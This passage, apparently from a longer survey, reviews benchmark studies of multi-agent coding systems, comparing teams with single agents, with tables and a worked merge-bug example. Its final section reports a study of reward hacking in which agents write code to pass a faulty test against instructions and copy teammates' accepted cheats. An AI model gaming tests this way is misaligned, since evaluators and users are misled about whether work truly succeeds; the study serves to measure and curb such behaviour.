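| GPT-5, high effort | 48.2 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.6 | 27.9 |
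| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.0 | 20.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.3 | 9.2 |

The first column covers all 800 ordinary scenarios, so differences of 2 or 3 points mean little. GPT-5's 30-point drop is large enough to matter. Some of it may come from deadlines, because exchanging messages takes time and GPT-5 was already slow.

Froger and colleagues also tested teams that mixed a strong and a weak model on the same scenarios. The team solved 8.5% of them with Llama 4 Maverick in every role and 29.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 in every role. The two mixed teams solved 16.2% and 18.3%, but the paper's table and text give opposite accounts of which team got which score. Upgrading either role helps, but the results don't show whether a limited budget is better spent on the main agent or on the agents it directs.

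### Two programmers and one codebase

The app agents in Gaia2 take orders from a main agent. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents of equal rank that have to change the same program. It has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task contains two features, such as two new options for the same function, and each agent sees the description of only one. The features are compatible, because the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes the tests for both. But in 77.3% of tasks, the reference solutions for the two separate features conflict.

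The agents run in OpenHands, each in its own container with its own copy of the code. They can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's files. When both have finished, the grader merges their changes into a single version of the code, and a small model resolves conflicts caused only by formatting. The grader then runs the tests for both features on the merged code, and the task counts as solved only if all of them pass.

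Git, the usual tool for merging, reports a conflict when two people change the same lines. It can't detect changes that are in different places but don't work together. Suppose the shipping program from the earlier examples contains this function:

```python
def shipping(total):      # euros
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5
```

One agent has to make the function work in cents, to avoid rounding errors. It updates every place that uses the function, and its tests pass:

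```python
def shipping(total):      # cents
    return 0 if total >= 5000 else 500
```

Meanwhile, the other agent adds gift wrapping for 3 euros, in a new file:

```python
def gift_total(total):    # euros
    return total + 3 + shipping(total)
```

Its test checks that a 60-euro order costs 63 euros with wrapping. In its own copy of the code, shipping is free at 60 euros, so this test passes too. Git merges the two versions without a conflict because they changed different files. In the merged program, the function treats 60 as 60 cents and charges 500 for shipping, so the gift order costs 563 euros. Either agent could have prevented this by telling the other which unit it was using. Running both sets of tests on the merged code would have revealed the error.

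Khatua and colleagues compared two agents with a single agent that implemented both features. The percentages follow from the published counts:

| Model | One agent (%) | Two agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 21.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.3 | 4.6 |

For the three strongest models, the drop is far too large to be chance, even though the tasks are not independent because they reuse the same 199 features. In total, the pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than the single agents. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 30%, which doesn't match these counts. Hao Zhu, one of the two lead researchers, calls the result "the curse of coordination" in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026).

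A shortage of steps probably does not explain the result, since each agent can take up to 100 actions and a higher limit did not help. But the single agent had a large advantage because it could run its finished program with both features in it, while the pair never saw the merged code. Human programmers who work separately normally merge their code, run the tests and repair whatever broke. The experiment is good evidence that these models could not avoid conflicts by talking, but much weaker evidence about how a team would do if it could repair the merged program.

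### What the messages were about

The agents messaged each other, some using as much as a fifth of their steps to do so. Messaging reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not raise the number of solved tasks. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of tasks both with and without messages.

A case from Jinja, a library for filling in templates, suggests why. Each agent had to add an option to a function that groups items. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and the other reversed the order. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words and agreed on exactly which lines each would edit, but they never settled the default value of the first option. The correct default was False, but the second agent reported it as True, and neither agent noticed. Khatua and colleagues distinguish between agreeing on where to edit, which the agents did fairly well,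 and agreeing on what the code should do, which they neglected.

The researchers read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained its plans, but the other did not take them into account. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, for example because an agent ignored a direct question. Broken promises are especially harmful because the partner can't check whether they were kept. One agent announced, with a check mark, that it had added two parameters to a function, but one of them was missing after the merge.

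Pairs that opened with a plan had merge conflicts in 29.4% of attempts, compared with 51.5% for the others. The pattern held at nearly every level of difficulty, so easier tasks don't explain the difference. Pairs that plan well may also be better in other ways, though. The successful pairs tended to make offers specific enough to accept or reject, such as dividing the file by line number.

A smaller experiment increased the number of agents on 46 tasks. Two agents succeeded in 68.6% of attempts, three in 46.5% and four in 30.0%. Some decline is unavoidable if each extra agent brings an extra feature, because all the features must work. If every feature had the same independent chance of success, the result for two agents would imply 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual scores were lower, which suggests that agents in larger teams interfered with each other's work, but the experiment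 did not test a single agent on three or four features for comparison.

### Five ways to arrange the same models

CooperBench tests one arrangement on one kind of work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements on six benchmarks, with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

- One agent works alone.
- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
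- In a centralized team, a coordinator divides the task and checks the results.
- In a decentralized team, the agents discuss the task in rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, and its other members can also talk to each other.

The table gives the average success rate for three of these. The values marked "about" follow from the published percentage changes:

| Work | One agent (%) | Independent (%) | Centralized (%) |
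|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | about 21 | about 32 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| Software repairs | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

Teams of agents did much better than single agents at financial analysis and much worse in Minecraft. Judging from the trajectories, a plausible reason is that the financial work was easier to divide usefully. To assess a merger, one agent could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, without waiting for each other. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A team split the lookup, an inventory check and the crafting among three agents, who had to discuss the first two jobs even though they took hardly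 any work.

Decentralized teams did best on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%), but scored only about 3 points higher than a single agent on each. The software repair and command-line tests used just 20 tasks per combination, so a single score there could be off by about 20 points. Averaging over eight models reduces this error, but small differences on these two tests are still weak evidence that one setup is better than another.

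Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is reasonable, since a strong agent has less to gain and discussion still uses some of the team's resources. But chance would also produce some of this pattern. If a single agent scores above 45% partly by luck, a team on the same tasks will probably score lower even if it is just as good. With 20 tasks per score, luck can have a large effect. The table also shows an exception to the rule, since centralized teams did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored only 34.4%.

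The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts success from the model, the task and the arrangement. They tested it on new combinations from the same six benchmarks, where it explained about 37% of the variation in results and picked the best arrangement 87% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is much less reliable at predicting success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task.

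Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure is an estimate of extra work based on the text in the logs. The share of tasks that failed rose from 53% to 63%, a factor of about 1.2.

### Parallel sub-agents in OpenHands

In OpenHands, the delegate action of 2024 let only one agent work at a time. In the rebuilt version, an agent can start several sub-agents in parallel and waits until all have finished. If three subtasks take 2, 3 and 10 minutes, the first agent gets its results after 10 minutes instead of 15. The total cost stays about the same or rises, because each sub-agent needs its own instructions and may read the same files as the others.

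This design suits separate searches but works less well when one result should change the rest of the work. If the two-minute sub-agent discovers that the plan rests on a misunderstanding, the parent can't stop the other two, and the user pays for all three.

If the sub-agents all edit one folder, one may overwrite another's work or run the tests while a file is half changed. Separate copies prevent this, but someone then has to merge them, with the risks that CooperBench exposed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that collaboration between agents needs further design. V1's log makes a failure easier to trace, but it does not resolve conflicts between edits.

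### Equal budgets

Several agents can save time by searching in different directions at once. Each has its own context window, so one agent's 50 pages of search results don't take up space another needs for its notes. A second agent may also catch a mistake that the first would keep missing.

A single agent has everything in one history, including which unit it chose for the shipping function and why, so it doesn't have to summarize this for anyone. It also uses less compute, since agents that communicate have to write and read messages.

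To compare a team of agents with a single agent, an evaluator has to give both the same resources. A team of four makes roughly four times as many model calls, and a single agent could also do more with four times the budget. Suppose the single agent succeeds at a task 40% of the time. If it makes four independent attempts and a reliable test identifies a successful one, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. Real attempts are less independent, and good tests are often unavailable, but a team that scores 60% on the same budget would still be weak evidence that teamwork helps.

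In Gaia2, Froger and colleagues allowed repeated attempts and varied how many of the apps had their own agents. Adding app agents made repeated attempts more productive for Llama 4 Maverick, but it did not improve Claude Sonnet 4's score for a given number of tokens.

It is harder to tell whether Kim and colleagues compared the arrangements on equal terms. They state that all arrangements used the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. Yet they report that teams needed between 58% and 515% more than a single agent, and describe this as a larger token budget. Across all six benchmarks, one agent succeeded 46.6% of the time and a centralized team 46.3%, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token. If the totals had been equal, successes per token would have been nearly equal too. If the teams did use more tokens, some of their gain in financial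 analysis may have come from the extra tokens, and their losses elsewhere are worse than they look.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends judging each additional agent by how much it adds relative to what it costs. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams that built web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members. Their total token use still rose with every agent added, so the per-agent figure doesn't show which team size is cheapest. An evaluator should therefore report a team's total cost and running time alongside its success rate, since a user in a hurry might sensibly pay three times as much for an answer in half the time.

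### How cheating spread between agents

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up reward hacking, which means earning a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could pass only by writing code specifically to satisfy that test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

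In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code that passed the tests as accepted and everything else as rejected. In the main results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone, 4% when the record contained only honest work, and 94% when it included a teammate's accepted cheat.

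Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. The teams had been told that any code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and Vaid traced the cheating to this line in their instructions. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given the line, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. The first cheating therefore had more to do with the instructions than with being in a team.

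GPT-4.1's rate of cheating rose from 9% to 86% when the record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In another experiment that Vaid cites, however, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents from copying them. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats still went on to cheat. The effect was probably limited because a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass a test that honest code can't pass.

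To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors. One agent in each network was a planted cheater, and nothing in the record was labelled as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

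The effect lasted longer within a single conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat later cheated on 70% of new problems whose records were empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared.

Warnings prevented most cheating if they came early. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat, naming the faulty test and the rule, reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Once the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Where a warning appears also seems to matter, because a note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect.

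Honest work could never pass in these experiments, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents cheat. The 256 agents in one network also provide much less evidence than 256 separate runs would, because they influence each other. But faulty tests are common in practice, as OpenAI found when it audited coding benchmarks. If agents share a record while working on such a benchmark, the evaluator should remove any cheats from the record, because marking them as rejected still leaves the method there for the next agent to copy.
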